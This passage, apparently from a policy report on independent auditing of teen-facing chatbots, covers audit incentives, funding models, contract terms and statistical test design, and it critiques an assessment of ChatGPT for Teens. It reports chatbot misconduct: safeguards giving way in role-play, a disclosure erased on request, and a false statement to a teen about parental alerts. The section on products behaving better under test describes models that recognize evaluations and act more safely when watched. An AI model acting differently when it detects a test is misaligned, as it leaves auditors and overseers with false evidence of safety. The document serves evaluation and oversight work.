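The new system didn't simply attract more honest firms. In the second year, 15 firms worked under both systems at once, and firms in this position reported more violations at plants in the new system. (Comparing their readings directly with the back-checks points the same way, but that result is statistically weaker.)

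About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. Plants probably cut pollution most where an honest report would have led to a severe penalty. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases below one and a half times. The estimated reduction also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it by a third to a half.

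Duflo and colleagues put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at about $7,300, though they call both figures tentative.

### Why nobody knows which change worked

Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Testing each change alone would have required many more plants. The researchers also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. Auditors could pocket the higher fee or share it with the plant if there were no back-checks. A reputation for leniency would still win auditors customers without random assignment, and random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking samples.

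Two findings suggest that accuracy pay and back-checks matter, though neither comes from a randomized comparison. Reported pollution in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as accuracy pay began, with no similar jump in the old system. Also, audit firms that had recently had a back-check at a plant in the old system became more accurate at such plants. There is no comparable evidence for random assignment or the central pool on their own, so a legislature that copied only the pool would not know whether it would work.

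The old system had qualified staff, a limit on how long a firm could keep a client and a threat of decertification, but 29% of its readings were still false passes. California's AB 1405 relies on a similar threat of removal, without requiring qualified staff or setting a time limit.

### Would it work for chatbots?

Much of a chatbot audit consists of judgments about conversations, such as whether a reply encouraged a lonely teenager to depend on the chatbot, rather than laboratory measurements like pollution readings. Very few organizations are competent to make these judgments at scale.

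The case for copying Gujarat is that a conflict of interest does more harm when an audit depends on judgment. Auditors there misreported even the concentration of particles in smoke, which can be measured. Auditors judging "disproportionate flattery" have far more room to favor a client. Parts of a chatbot audit are also easier to back-check than a factory's emissions. Emissions can change in the ten days between two visits, but a stored conversation stays the same, so a second team can grade exactly what the auditor graded. Checking delivery times for parental alerts takes hardly any judgment.

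Honest graders will disagree about some conversations, but if they apply the same standard, neither should be consistently more lenient. Suppose a second team regrades 400 conversations and disagrees with the auditor about 40. The auditor should be the more lenient one in about 20 of these. If it is more lenient in 35, the imbalance is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Gujarat pay formula used the same idea, averaging the differences so that errors in opposite directions largely canceled out.

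One objection to random assignment is that there may be too few qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 participating audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, all trained in a standard procedure. If only four firms can audit a large chatbot, and two of them have consulted for the operator, only two are left to choose from. A new auditor also needs months to learn the operator's systems. Duflo and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where the work is complex.

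Paying auditors for accuracy is even harder to copy. An auditor who earns more for matching the second team will learn to grade as that team does, including its mistakes. Auditors are most valuable when they find a failure that nobody had listed, but they earn nothing extra for this if the second team only rechecks listed items. A bonus for each failure found would create the opposite bias, toward reporting too many.

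The most serious objection is that more honest audits may change little if the people who can impose penalties don't see them. Gujarat's regulator received every report and could cut off a factory's electricity. Under Adam's Law, California's Attorney General automatically receives only a summary that the operator sends.

The case seems strong for having someone other than the operator choose the auditor, and for paying the auditor a fixed fee that covers the work. This removes the same incentive in both trades. Back-checks should work for stored conversations and records. Paying auditors for accuracy should wait until researchers know how often honest graders disagree, and perhaps should never apply to the vaguest criteria.

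### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

After Enron, the U.S. Congress took a more cautious approach in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which lets public companies keep choosing and paying their auditors but restricts other ties between them. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the U.S. markets regulator, supported making companies change audit firms regularly, but the act did not require it.

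**Side services.** An audit firm may not sell an audit client services such as bookkeeping, valuations, internal auditing, legal work or the design of financial computer systems. It may give tax advice if the client's audit committee approves in advance. It is unclear whether the banned services did harm. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) studied companies that had to correct their accounts before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and found no clear link between corrections and the fees companies paid their auditors for computer systems or internal auditing. Companies that bought tax advice from their auditors corrected their accounts less often.

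**Partner rotation.** The partner who leads an audit and the one who reviews it must each hand over after five years. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found that auditors in China, which has a similar rule, corrected more errors in the outgoing partner's last year and the new partner's first. Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans (2017) found that U.S. companies discovered more past errors after a change of partner. But Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021), with a much larger U.S. sample, found little benefit from changing partners and no sign that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed.

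**Waiting period.** A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive, finance chief or similar officer worked on the company's audit for that firm within the previous year. Menon and Williams (2004) found signs of manipulated profits at companies that had hired partners from their audit firm into senior jobs, but Geiger, North and O'Connell (2005) found no such effect for a broader group of hires.

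Under the act, an audit committee of directors with no other financial ties to the company must appoint, pay and oversee the auditor. This is the closest the act comes to changing who chooses the auditor. Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright (2010) interviewed 30 experienced auditors, who described the committees as more active and expert than before. But many said that managers still strongly influenced which firm the company hired or dismissed.

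These rules took effect alongside a new regulator that inspects auditors' work, so researchers struggle to credit any one of them with an improvement, much as in Gujarat. The evidence for partner rotation is too weak to make it a priority in AI, where a firm may have only one person able to lead the audit. The ban on side services is more useful than the research suggests, because it costs little and removes an obvious reason for suspicion. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) apply the ban to AI, recommending that evaluators not sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate.

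### Five ways to appoint and pay

| Who appoints and pays | Cost | Likely bias | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator picks and pays | Audit fee only, roughly $300,000 to over $1 million | Toward the client | None, which is why it is the default |
| A regulator assigns the auditor and a levy pays | Audit fees plus administration and repeat checks | Toward whoever controls the fund | Needs a law and a new institution |
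| An insurer pays | Audit fee, passed on in premiums | Toward harms that produce insured claims | Insurers may refuse to cover AI at all |
| A consumer body buys the product | A few subscriptions, plus staff | Toward failures that interest its readers | No access to the operator's records |
| The state tests | Salaries and computing, from taxes | Toward the government's priorities | Skilled staff and changes of government |

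**A regulator and a levy.** Kalkar and colleagues set out the most detailed plan for this model. Companies would pay compulsory fees in advance, on a sliding scale, into a fund that neither they nor the evaluators help to govern. Evaluators would bid by submitting an audit plan. A committee would reject any evaluator that lacked the necessary skills or security, then compare the prices of the rest. The company could object to the chosen evaluator over a conflict of interest or missing expertise, but could not propose one it preferred. The fund would pay the evaluator at agreed milestones and keep a reserve for retests that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block.

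Operators can afford the levy. Suppose 50 operators each need a $1 million audit every two years, at a total cost of $25 million a year, and repeat checks and administration add $5 million. If the operators' combined annual revenue is $150 billion, the levy would be 0.02% of it.

Similar levies already exist. Public companies and broker-dealers must pay fees that fund the U.S. accounting regulator, and drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products since 1992. Companies that pay such fees can still regain influence. The drug industry, for example, negotiates the fees and review deadlines with the FDA every five years. A central fund also concentrates the risk, because industry influence over the fund could compromise every audit, while an operator's influence over the auditor it appointed compromises only one.

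Tech Policy Press published a proposal for a voluntary version, in which leading AI companies would pay into a common assessment fund and the Frontier Model Forum would convene the founding members. This could start sooner, but the Forum is the industry's own body, and a company could stop contributing after a harsh report. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem*, a forum post, sensibly suggests that no funder should be indispensable to an evaluator and that companies should have no seats on the evaluator's board.

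**An insurer.** An insurer that underestimates a risk loses money, so it has good reason to want an accurate audit. Brundage and colleagues describe insurers as "natural principals for auditing services", though they don't recommend any one payment model. (Two of the paper's authors work at the AI Underwriting Company. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, that company also helps fund AVERI, Brundage's institute.)

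An insurer cares about claims, which may not reflect how much harm a product does. A teenager's suicide may lead to an expensive lawsuit, while 100,000 teenagers who sleep badly because they talk to a chatbot at night probably won't. An insurer that learns of a fault can also raise the premium without disclosing the fault, and an operator can shop for a lenient insurer as easily as for a lenient auditor. Insurers may also stop funding audits. Fire insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organization, in its early years, but manufacturers' fees later replaced their money.

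**A consumer body.** Consumer Reports, an American non-profit, buys the products it tests from ordinary shops without telling the manufacturer. It accepts no advertising or free samples. Most of its income comes from members, though it also earns commissions when readers buy through its shopping links. This arrangement is the most independent of the five. Buying chatbot access this way would also be cheap, since a hundred accounts at $20 a month cost $24,000 a year, less than one tester's salary.

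A consumer body has access only to what customers see. It is also hard to fund, because its warnings about a chatbot spread to people who never paid for them. The Youth AI Safety Institute tests in much the same way but accepts some industry money. A consumer body works best as a check on the official audit. If its testers keep finding failures that the auditor missed, the auditor's work is inadequate.

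A state laboratory doesn't depend on the operator for business, and the law can give it access that no private auditor could negotiate. The UK's AI Security Institute, one of the largest, has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. Kalkar and colleagues warn that political shifts, budget restrictions and salary caps can weaken government bodies. A government seeking investment from an AI company may also prefer not to embarrass it.

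Few countries could do this alone. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 joint test of AI agents by several national institutes. Kenya's researchers wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and prepared test data in Kiswahili, but Singapore and the UK led the main testing. There is no record of Kenya running the models itself.

A company can pay for oversight without fully controlling it. Britain's financial regulator can order a "skilled person" review of a firm, at the firm's expense, and may appoint the reviewer itself. This needs no central fund and would suit cases where an operator's own audit looks doubtful. A company can also choose to give up some control over funding, as Meta did with the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's content decisions. Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million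 for six years. The trust protects money already paid in, but Meta decides whether to add more.

The best model for large consumer products seems to be a levy that pays for assigned auditors, with a consumer body also testing the products. This model won't be ready for the first audits under Adam's Law. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called for progress on alternatives to company-paid audits by the end of the year, but in November Kalkar and colleagues found that the leading companies still chose and paid their own evaluators. An operator that wants a credible audit in 2028 could put the fees for two audits into a trust and let an outside trustee choose the auditor.

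### AEF-1 and stricter terms

AEF-1, the standard that the AI Evaluator Forum's members wrote for their own work, sets conditions for individual evaluations. As Adan and colleagues summarize it, the evaluator must at least be able to send the system any questions it likes, and should ideally have access to the model's internals. It also needs enough computing power to explore, enough time to be thorough, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. Payment must not depend on the findings, and evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Kalkar and colleagues add that people who hold shares in the company, or whose immediate family does, should recuse themselves.

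SecureBio, a Forum member that tests models for biological risks, says it applies the standard by charging some companies for the cost of an assessment, refusing money from others and disclosing which it did. A developer sees the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but it cannot remove results for being unfavorable. If SecureBio redacts anything, it says whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

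Some of SecureBio's other practices would suit a consumer audit. It keeps some test tasks private and compares a model's scores on them with the model's scores on tasks SecureBio has shared, which can reveal that a developer has trained for the test. It gives developers only summary scores, so they can't fix individual answers. It also publishes its own report alongside the company's, so nobody has to rely on the company's account of SecureBio's findings.

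AEF-1 relies mainly on disclosure, which reveals a conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. The standard also has the gaps on job offers and competitors' control that Bak-Coleman identified. Adan and colleagues add that AEF-1 assumes the evaluator already has access and doesn't address who could take it away. They examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed their own tests, but depended on others for computing power or model access, were never more than partly independent. They count a provider's free credits as a weaker basis for independence than a grant. The budget for a commercial audit should therefore include computing power, so that the auditor doesn't have to accept it for free.

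Beyond disclosure, Brundage and colleagues want audit firms to avoid depending heavily on one client, to keep audits separate from consulting, and to observe cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies in either direction. Where a long wait would exclude too many experts, a recent employee of an AI company could do a narrow technical job as a subcontractor but not lead the audit. They also propose public registers of auditors' financial ties, and standard contracts so that operators can't seek out auditors who offer more lenient terms.

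In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out two drawbacks of stricter rules: rotating evaluators means losing people who understand the company's systems, and cooling-off periods make recruitment harder by limiting people's later careers. They consider a ban on everyone with past ties to an AI developer impractical, and rely more on disclosure and managing conflicts case by case. That is reasonable for junior specialists, but the person who signs the opinion should meet the stricter standard, since an audit needs only one such person.

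### What the contract should contain

Until the law supplies these protections, the contract between the operator and the auditor has to. The periods and percentages below are suggestions.

1. **Appointment.** Independent directors or an outside trustee choose the auditor and receive its report. The managers who built the product would otherwise be hiring the person who judges it.
2. **Fee.** The operator pays a fixed sum into a separate account before work begins. The auditor draws on it at milestones, such as the delivery of the evidence file, and no payment requires the operator to agree with the findings. This prevents the operator from holding back the last installment during an argument about the draft.
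3. **Term.** The appointment covers two audits and cannot be renewed. The auditor then has time to learn the systems but no third audit to hope for.
4. **Dismissal.** The operator may dismiss the auditor only for listed reasons, such as a security breach, and the auditor may publish its own account of the dismissal. Otherwise the fixed term means little.
5. **Other services.** The auditor and its affiliates sell the operator nothing else during the term or for two years afterward. Suggesting a remedy in the report is fine, but a contract to build it would lead the auditor to judge its own work.
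6. **Jobs.** Nobody on the team discusses employment with the operator during the audit or joins it for 12 months afterward. AB 1405 bans only the first of these. People who worked for the operator in the previous two years may not lead the audit.
7. **Interests.** The lead auditor holds no shares in the operator. The report lists the team's other financial ties, any donations from the operator's staff or investors, and any free use of its products, because readers can't allow for ties they don't know about.
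8. **Scope.** The auditor may follow up unexpected problems, using a reserve of 15% of the fee that the trustee or independent directors control. Without a reserve, every surprise means asking the operator for more money.
9. **Time and access.** The contract sets a minimum testing period and lists the records, staff and accounts available. The period restarts if the operator changes the product during testing. The auditor must report any refusal and may draw an adverse inference from it.
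10. **Test security.** The operator may not watch the tests, train on them or see the private tasks. A product that has learned the questions will pass without being safer.
11. **Draft report.** The operator has ten working days to correct facts and mark confidential material. The auditor keeps a record of every requested change and its answer, so that a later reviewer can see whether the client had any findings softened.
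12. **Publication.** The auditor may publish its opinion without the operator's consent, and correct the operator in public if it misquotes the result. Redactions must fall within listed categories, and the auditor indicates whether they change what a reader would conclude. No clause may forbid criticism of the operator.
13. **Repeat checks.** The operator agrees in advance to let a second party redo a random part of the audit, and the auditor keeps the necessary records. In Gujarat, a 20% chance of this was part of the package that worked.
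14. **Legal protection.** The operator won't sue the auditor or close its accounts over good-faith testing within the agreed methods. Consumer products often ban the behavior that a tester has to imitate, and a small audit firm might drop a sound finding to avoid a lawsuit it couldn't afford.
15. **Signature.** The lead auditor signs the report by name. A firm can spread the blame for a false pass among its staff, but a named person can't.

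## Testing how the product behaves with users

In a behavior test, the auditor sends the product messages that users might send and grades the replies against the criteria. Anyone with an account can find a bad reply, but measuring how often bad replies occur is much harder because the result depends on which messages the tester chose, what information the system had about the account, and who graded the replies.

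### Writing the cases

A test case specifies a user, a situation, one or more messages and a rule for grading the reply. Suppose the chatbot must give a working crisis line to anyone who describes a plan to self-harm. The auditor needs cases in which the user states the plan outright, and harder ones in which the user reveals it through slang, a joke or a question about "a friend". Some users should mention it in their first message and others after an hour of talk about homework.

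The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, the assessment behind the "unacceptable risk" rating of October 2026, includes invented users such as a 13-year-old with a history of self-harm. This user asks for dangerous advice, is refused, and tries again under the pretext of a school project and then of cooking dinner. A filter that looks for particular words would probably catch the first request and miss the later ones.

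The test should include some users who need no help, so that it also catches overreaction. The institute's experts judged that none of its 30 prompts about ADHD called for a crisis resource, but 27 of ChatGPT's replies included one.

Experts should decide what a good reply must contain before anyone sees the replies. The Youth AI Safety Institute had three child and adolescent psychiatrists mark in advance which of its 390 mental health prompts warranted a crisis resource, and they chose 201. The institute also published its open questions about the product, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, before it began testing the new mode. The auditor should keep the cases secret and reserve about a third of them for a retest.

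### Accounts, versions and settings

An auditor has to confirm that each account is running the product under test. OpenAI switched on its teen features gradually, so the Youth AI Safety Institute checked that its accounts had them before repeating its earlier tests. A feature can also arrive later than the mode it belongs to. OpenAI announced parental alerts about eating disorders on August 18, 2026, but they went live on September 10, more than two weeks after the second round of testing began. A conversation about purging on September 1 could not have triggered one. The auditor should therefore record the date of each conversation as well as the dates of the whole test.

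Two accounts can also get different versions on the same day, because operators experiment on their users. During a simulated psychotic episode, ChatGPT asked the institute's tester to compare two replies from a new version. The request was itself a fault. Because of such experiments, an auditor should also spread the cases over many accounts and ask the operator which experiments were running.

Memory can also distort the results. The institute ran hundreds of prompts, on a dozen or more conditions, through the same accounts with memory on. By the time a tester asked about ADHD, ChatGPT may have had weeks of apparent crises to draw on, which could explain some of the needless referrals. Using a new account for every case avoids this, but real teenagers don't use new accounts. It is better to run most cases on new accounts and repeat some on accounts with several weeks of ordinary conversation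 about school and games.

### Single messages, long conversations and repeats

Tests that use single messages take little effort and make products easy to compare, but they can't show whether a safeguard weakens during a conversation or depends on its length. In nearly 2,000 prompts on ChatGPT for Teens, the institute's testers saw two break reminders, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions of almost 400 prompts divided among several chats. The reminders apparently depend on the length of one chat rather than the time a teenager spends in the app, which testers could notice only by varying both.

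Long conversations are harder to standardize. If the tester sends a fixed script, the tenth message may make no sense after the ninth reply. If the tester improvises, each product faces a different test. A reasonable compromise is to script the opening and a few key disclosures, and let the tester improvise in between.

A chatbot can answer the same message differently each time, so one run of a test case is not enough. A chatbot that handles a message correctly 95% of the time has about a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten runs. Repeated runs measure only how reliably the product handles one situation, so testers also need new cases to learn how many situations it can handle.

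### Human graders and AI graders

A simple program can check whether a reply contains a hotline number, but deciding whether the reply encouraged a lonely teenager to rely on the chatbot takes judgment, and people judge differently. The Youth AI Safety Institute had at least three experts review the quality of each prompt's replies, but it did not calculate how much they agreed. This omission matters much more for its findings about friend-like language than for its hotline counts, where it matters little.

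Simple agreement rates can be misleading. Suppose two graders each pass 180 of 200 replies and give the same grade to 180, for an agreement rate of 90%. Each grader fails 20 replies, but only 10 of these are the same, so they agree on only a third of the 30 replies that at least one of them failed. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more agreement than chance would produce. Here it is about 0.44, which is too low for a criterion with a strict pass mark. The auditor should then rewrite the grading rule with examples and have both graders start again on new replies.

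AI graders are fast and don't get tired. A clinician who spent three minutes on each of the 32,555 conversations in *SAFE-Teen* would need about 1,600 hours to read them all. But an AI grader may miss the same things as the chatbot it grades, especially if both come from the same company. In *Making AI safety evaluations smarter*, Torney treats these shared blind spots as an unsolved problem for the whole field, including human reviewers and the institute where Torney runs assessments.

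Small grading errors also distort low failure rates. Suppose 3% of replies are bad, and an AI grader catches 80% of those but wrongly fails 2% of the good ones. The measured failure rate will be 4.3%, and nearly half of the failed replies will be good. Clinicians can remove these false alarms by regrading every reply the AI failed. They should also regrade a random sample of the replies it passed. If they find no bad replies in a sample of 300, then probably fewer than 1 in 100 of the replies the AI passed are bad.

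AI graders are therefore most useful for sorting replies, while clinicians decide the doubtful cases and check a sample of the rest. Graders, whether AI or human, should not be told which product generated a reply or whether it came before or after a fix.

### Simulated users and real ones

Auditors can't ask suicidal teenagers to test a chatbot, so a researcher or an AI model has to play them. An AI model can hold thousands of conversations overnight, but it may write in full sentences, explain the teenager's feelings too clearly and reveal secrets too soon, all of which make the test easier for the chatbot. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes a slower method, in which researchers adopt a range of teenage personas and draw on examples of real conversations between children. Torney concedes that a researcher using a test account still differs from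 a teenager using the product in daily life, and says a full assessment can take weeks, by which time the product may have changed.

Real teenagers can help with testing without being put at risk. They can correct the slang in invented conversations, or try to tell those conversations from real ones that other teenagers have agreed to share. If they can easily pick out the invented ones, a chatbot may be able to as well. Adam's Law requires tests with children and parents, which are a good way to learn whether a parent understands an alert. To learn how the product treats teenagers in real crises, auditors would need the operator's own records.

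### How many cases are enough

Suppose the criterion is a 95% success rate and a product passes 97 of 100 test cases. This result doesn't show that the product meets the criterion, because its true success rate could still be below 95%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true success rates that fit the result, runs from about 92% to 99%.

| Result | Score | 95% confidence interval |
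|---|---|---|
| 97 of 100 | 97% | 92% to 99% |
| 100 of 100 | 100% | 96% to 100% |
| 485 of 500 | 97% | 95.1% to 98.3% |
| 970 of 1,000 | 97% | 95.7% to 98.0% |

With 100 cases, only a perfect score puts the whole interval above 95%. With 500, a score of 97% just does it.

Uncertainty can also favor the operator. If 93 of 100 cases pass, the confidence interval for the pass rate runs from 86% to 97%. If the threshold falls inside that interval, the operator can say that nobody has proved a failure. The criterion should therefore state in advance who gets the benefit of the doubt. For severe harms it should be the users, so the bottom of the interval has to be above the threshold.

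Ruling out rare failures takes far more cases. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent cases all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which is the highest failure rate still plausible if every case passes. After 100 passes in a row, the failure rate could still be 3%. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, the auditor needs about 3,000 cases without a failure, or about 4,700 with one failure.

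Even a low failure rate can produce many bad replies when a product has many users. OpenAI claims more than a billion weekly users for ChatGPT. If one in 1,000 of them had a conversation about suicide in a given week (an invented figure), there would be about a million such conversations. A failure rate of 3% would mean about 30,000 bad replies a week, and a rate of 0.1% would mean about 1,000. The Youth AI Safety Institute takes scale into account in its ratings for this reason. These estimates assume that the test cases resemble real conversations. If the auditor deliberately wrote hard ones, the failure rate in ordinary use will probably be lower.

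The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, and 3,000 rewordings of one message are not. A chatbot that handles the first version correctly will probably handle the rest correctly too. Suppose the auditor writes 100 situations and 30 versions of each. If results within a situation have a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 cases carry about as much information as 3,000 / (1 + 29 × 0.5) ≈ 194 independent cases. A run with no failures would then rule out only failure rates above about 1.5%. Messages within a conversation are also correlated, so a conversation of 40 messages counts as one case.

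### The assessment of ChatGPT for Teens

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts. It ran about half from July 13 to August 17, 2026, before ChatGPT for Teens launched, and half from August 25 to September 28. The teenage accounts had stated ages of 13 to 17. Some were linked to a parent's account, and testers mostly kept the default settings.

For crisis referrals, the institute ran the same 201 prompts before and after the launch.

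| What the reply contained | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals. The interval around its 74% rate is about 68% to 80%, well below the institute's 95% threshold. The fall from 77% to 74% could be chance, but the 10-point fall in hotlines probably isn't.

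Individual topics had large changes in both directions that the averages don't show. The share of replies that included a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on depression and from 64% to 32% on psychosis, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. On suicide and self-harm, it fell from 88% to 77%, while the share that included any resource stayed at 88%.

The institute applies its 95% threshold to five severe harms: suicide and self-harm, sexual exploitation, dangerous substances, disordered eating, and the reinforcement of delusions or other beliefs that reflect impaired reality. ChatGPT scored below the threshold on suicide and self-harm, disordered eating and impaired reality. Each category has far fewer than 201 prompts, so these results are less certain than the overall one. For example, if 35 of 40 replies passed, the score would be 88%, with a confidence interval from 73% to 96%.

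ChatGPT's score depends heavily on what counts as a referral. It would have been at least 94% overall if replies that only told the teenager to talk to a trusted adult had counted. The stricter rule is defensible because the nearest adult is sometimes the danger. One of the institute's invented users, for example, lives with an abusive father. The clinicians found many of ChatGPT's replies sound, and a missed referral does not mean that it ignored the crisis.

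For parental alerts, testers held crisis conversations on more than a dozen new free accounts linked to a parent. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, with explicit disclosures from the start, and no parent received an alert. Alerts did arrive for two accounts that testers had used for weeks. Before the launch, one account produced two alerts from 990 prompts, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, another produced two from 450 prompts, both within an hour. (Newspapers made much of the two alerts from 450 prompts, but nobody would want a parent to receive hundreds, so this is not a failure rate.)

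The institute concluded that alerts depend on an account's history and not on how serious a message is. That fits the evidence, but the older accounts were also paid and had been linked to a parent for weeks. To find out which difference matters, a tester could link 60 accounts, wait several days, fill half of them with weeks of sensitive conversation, and then hold the same crisis conversation on all of them.

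ChatGPT told a 16-year-old user that it would not contact the user's parents, although the account had parental notifications turned on. A single transcript is enough to prove that this can happen, without any statistics.

To test the age estimate, the institute registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and had testers behave like young teenagers. In about 1,000 prompts over seven days, the testers discussed puberty, locker combinations and middle school homework, and said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never moved an account into the teen mode.

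ChatGPT refused all explicit romantic and sexual role-play, generally gave no methods of self-harm or plans for restrictive eating, and named only current hotlines. Its safeguards were weaker in borderline cases. It declined to play a scene in which someone threatens herself with a gun, then played it in the next sentence. It also answered "Are you cheating on me?" in the role of a partner. When a tester described symptoms of psychosis and then claimed to have been joking, ChatGPT agreed to erase the disclosure from its memory.

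Under the institute's rating method, a severe harm makes a product an unacceptable risk unless the harm is unlikely, and strengths elsewhere can't offset it. ChatGPT missed the threshold on suicide, so it could not get a mild overall rating. The institute admits that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the comparison doesn't show that the teen mode made anything worse. Running the same prompts on adult accounts in both rounds would have helped, because a fall in referrals there too would have suggested that a model change was the cause. The tests also left out voice mode and took place only in the San Francisco Bay Area.

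### OpenAI's objections

OpenAI told reporters that the tests did not reflect how its safeguards work in practice. Its main complaint was about the alerts. According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), the company said that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. A representative said in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) that OpenAI checks a parent's identity when accounts are linked, which can take several hours. The company has committed to sending alerts in less than an hour once that check is complete.

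This is a good objection to part of one test. The Youth AI Safety Institute checked its records and found that some of the new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It should have published the number in each group and dropped the first group from the result. The second group's result is still hard to explain. If OpenAI's system alerted parents in 95% of such cases, the chance that even three independent accounts would all produce no alert is 1 in 8,000. However, OpenAI has never promised 95%, and its human reviewers may have recognized some of the conversations as staged, since few teenagers open a new account and go straight into an hour-long crisis.

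The institute says OpenAI mentioned the delay only after seeing a draft of the assessment, and then added it to a help page. Until then, parents who had linked an account could reasonably assume that alerts were on.

OpenAI's objection goes further on age estimation. The company told Fried that the system uses several signals and can take up to two weeks to decide, with some extra protections in the meantime. The institute stopped after seven days, so it showed only that the system hadn't worked within a week. The sample was also small. Even if five accounts never switch, the system could still be identifying as many as 45% of such users. A fair test would follow at least 60 accounts for a month. But even if the system works as OpenAI describes, a 13-year-old who enters a false birth date could spend two weeks with weaker protections, and an auditor should report that.

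OpenAI's own data showed more hotlines reaching under-18s, which doesn't necessarily contradict the institute's findings. Suppose 700 of every 1,000 real crisis conversations concerned substance use and 300 concerned depression. At the rates the institute measured, the number of replies with a hotline would rise from 217 to 415, even though teenagers with depression had almost stopped getting one. The total could also rise because more teenagers used the product, or because ChatGPT gave hotlines to people who didn't need them. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the rate of hotline referrals for each topic, with clinicians deciding which conversations needed one.

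None of OpenAI's reported objections explains the violent role-play or the erased disclosure. The alert test needs to be repeated with properly linked accounts, and the age test needs to run longer. The finding of a shortfall in referrals still holds unless OpenAI publishes better data.

### When a product behaves better under test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests from signals such as speed, air pressure and steering wheel position. The software ran the full pollution controls only when it detected a test. In 2013 West Virginia University researchers working for the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the U.S. limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both met the limit in the laboratory.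 Volkswagen blamed technical problems and issued a software update, but California's regulator retested the cars and still found too much pollution. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

Comparing laboratory and road results exposed the software. More laboratory tests would not have, because the laboratory had measured the exhaust correctly. The equivalent for a chatbot is to compare test results from accounts the operator knows about with results from ordinary accounts it can't identify. If 485 of 500 cases pass on the known accounts and 465 of 500 on the others, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Covert tests can also find problems that announced tests might miss. The U.S. Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the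 agency's covert testers used common AI platforms to create viable attack plans.

Hidden accounts won't help if the model can detect a test from the conversation. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to sort 1,000 records into tests and real use. The best model did much better than chance, though not quite as well as people. Later in 2025, Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signals linked to recognizing tests, it misbehaved somewhat more often. Newer models are presumably at least as good at detecting tests.

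Developers train models on many tests, and a model may learn to be careful whenever a message looks like a test. This can happen without anyone intending to cheat, unlike in the case of Volkswagen's emissions software.

A product may behave better when it recognizes a test. To check for this, the auditor can have a separate model try to pick out the tests from a mixture of test cases and real conversations that users have agreed to share. If the model succeeds, the auditor should rewrite the obvious cases with spelling mistakes, changes of subject and ordinary talk about homework, and compare the product's scores on the old and new versions. A lower score on the realistic versions suggests that the original test overstated the product's safety. No result can prove that the product never recognizes a test, so the auditor also needs evidence from the operator's records.

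### Retesting after a fix

When the operator says it has fixed a failure, the auditor should first repeat the cases that failed. Passing them is weak evidence on its own, because the operator may have fixed only the responses to those exact messages. The cases set aside at the start are a better test. If the old cases now pass 99% of the time and the unused ones 88%, the improvement is mostly specific to the old cases.

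The auditor should also rerun the cases that passed before. Between the institute's two rounds of testing, ChatGPT became much better at offering hotlines to teenagers who mentioned drugs and much worse at offering them to those who described depression. A retest limited to substance use would have shown only the improvement.

The report should give the result of every round of testing. A chatbot with a true success rate of 92% will score 95 or more out of 100 about 18% of the time by luck. An operator that can test five times and publish only the best score has a 63% chance of appearing to meet a 95% threshold without improving the chatbot.

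## Checking the company's controls and records

A chatbot can pass every behavior test while 400 crisis reports sit unread in its operator's queue. Behavior tests measure how the product responds to users, not whether the operator notices when a user comes to harm, whether anyone acts on it, or whether a worried employee could have stopped the launch. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole company by examining one part in isolation. To avoid this error, the auditor also has to examine the operator's records and talk to its staff.

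### Design and operation

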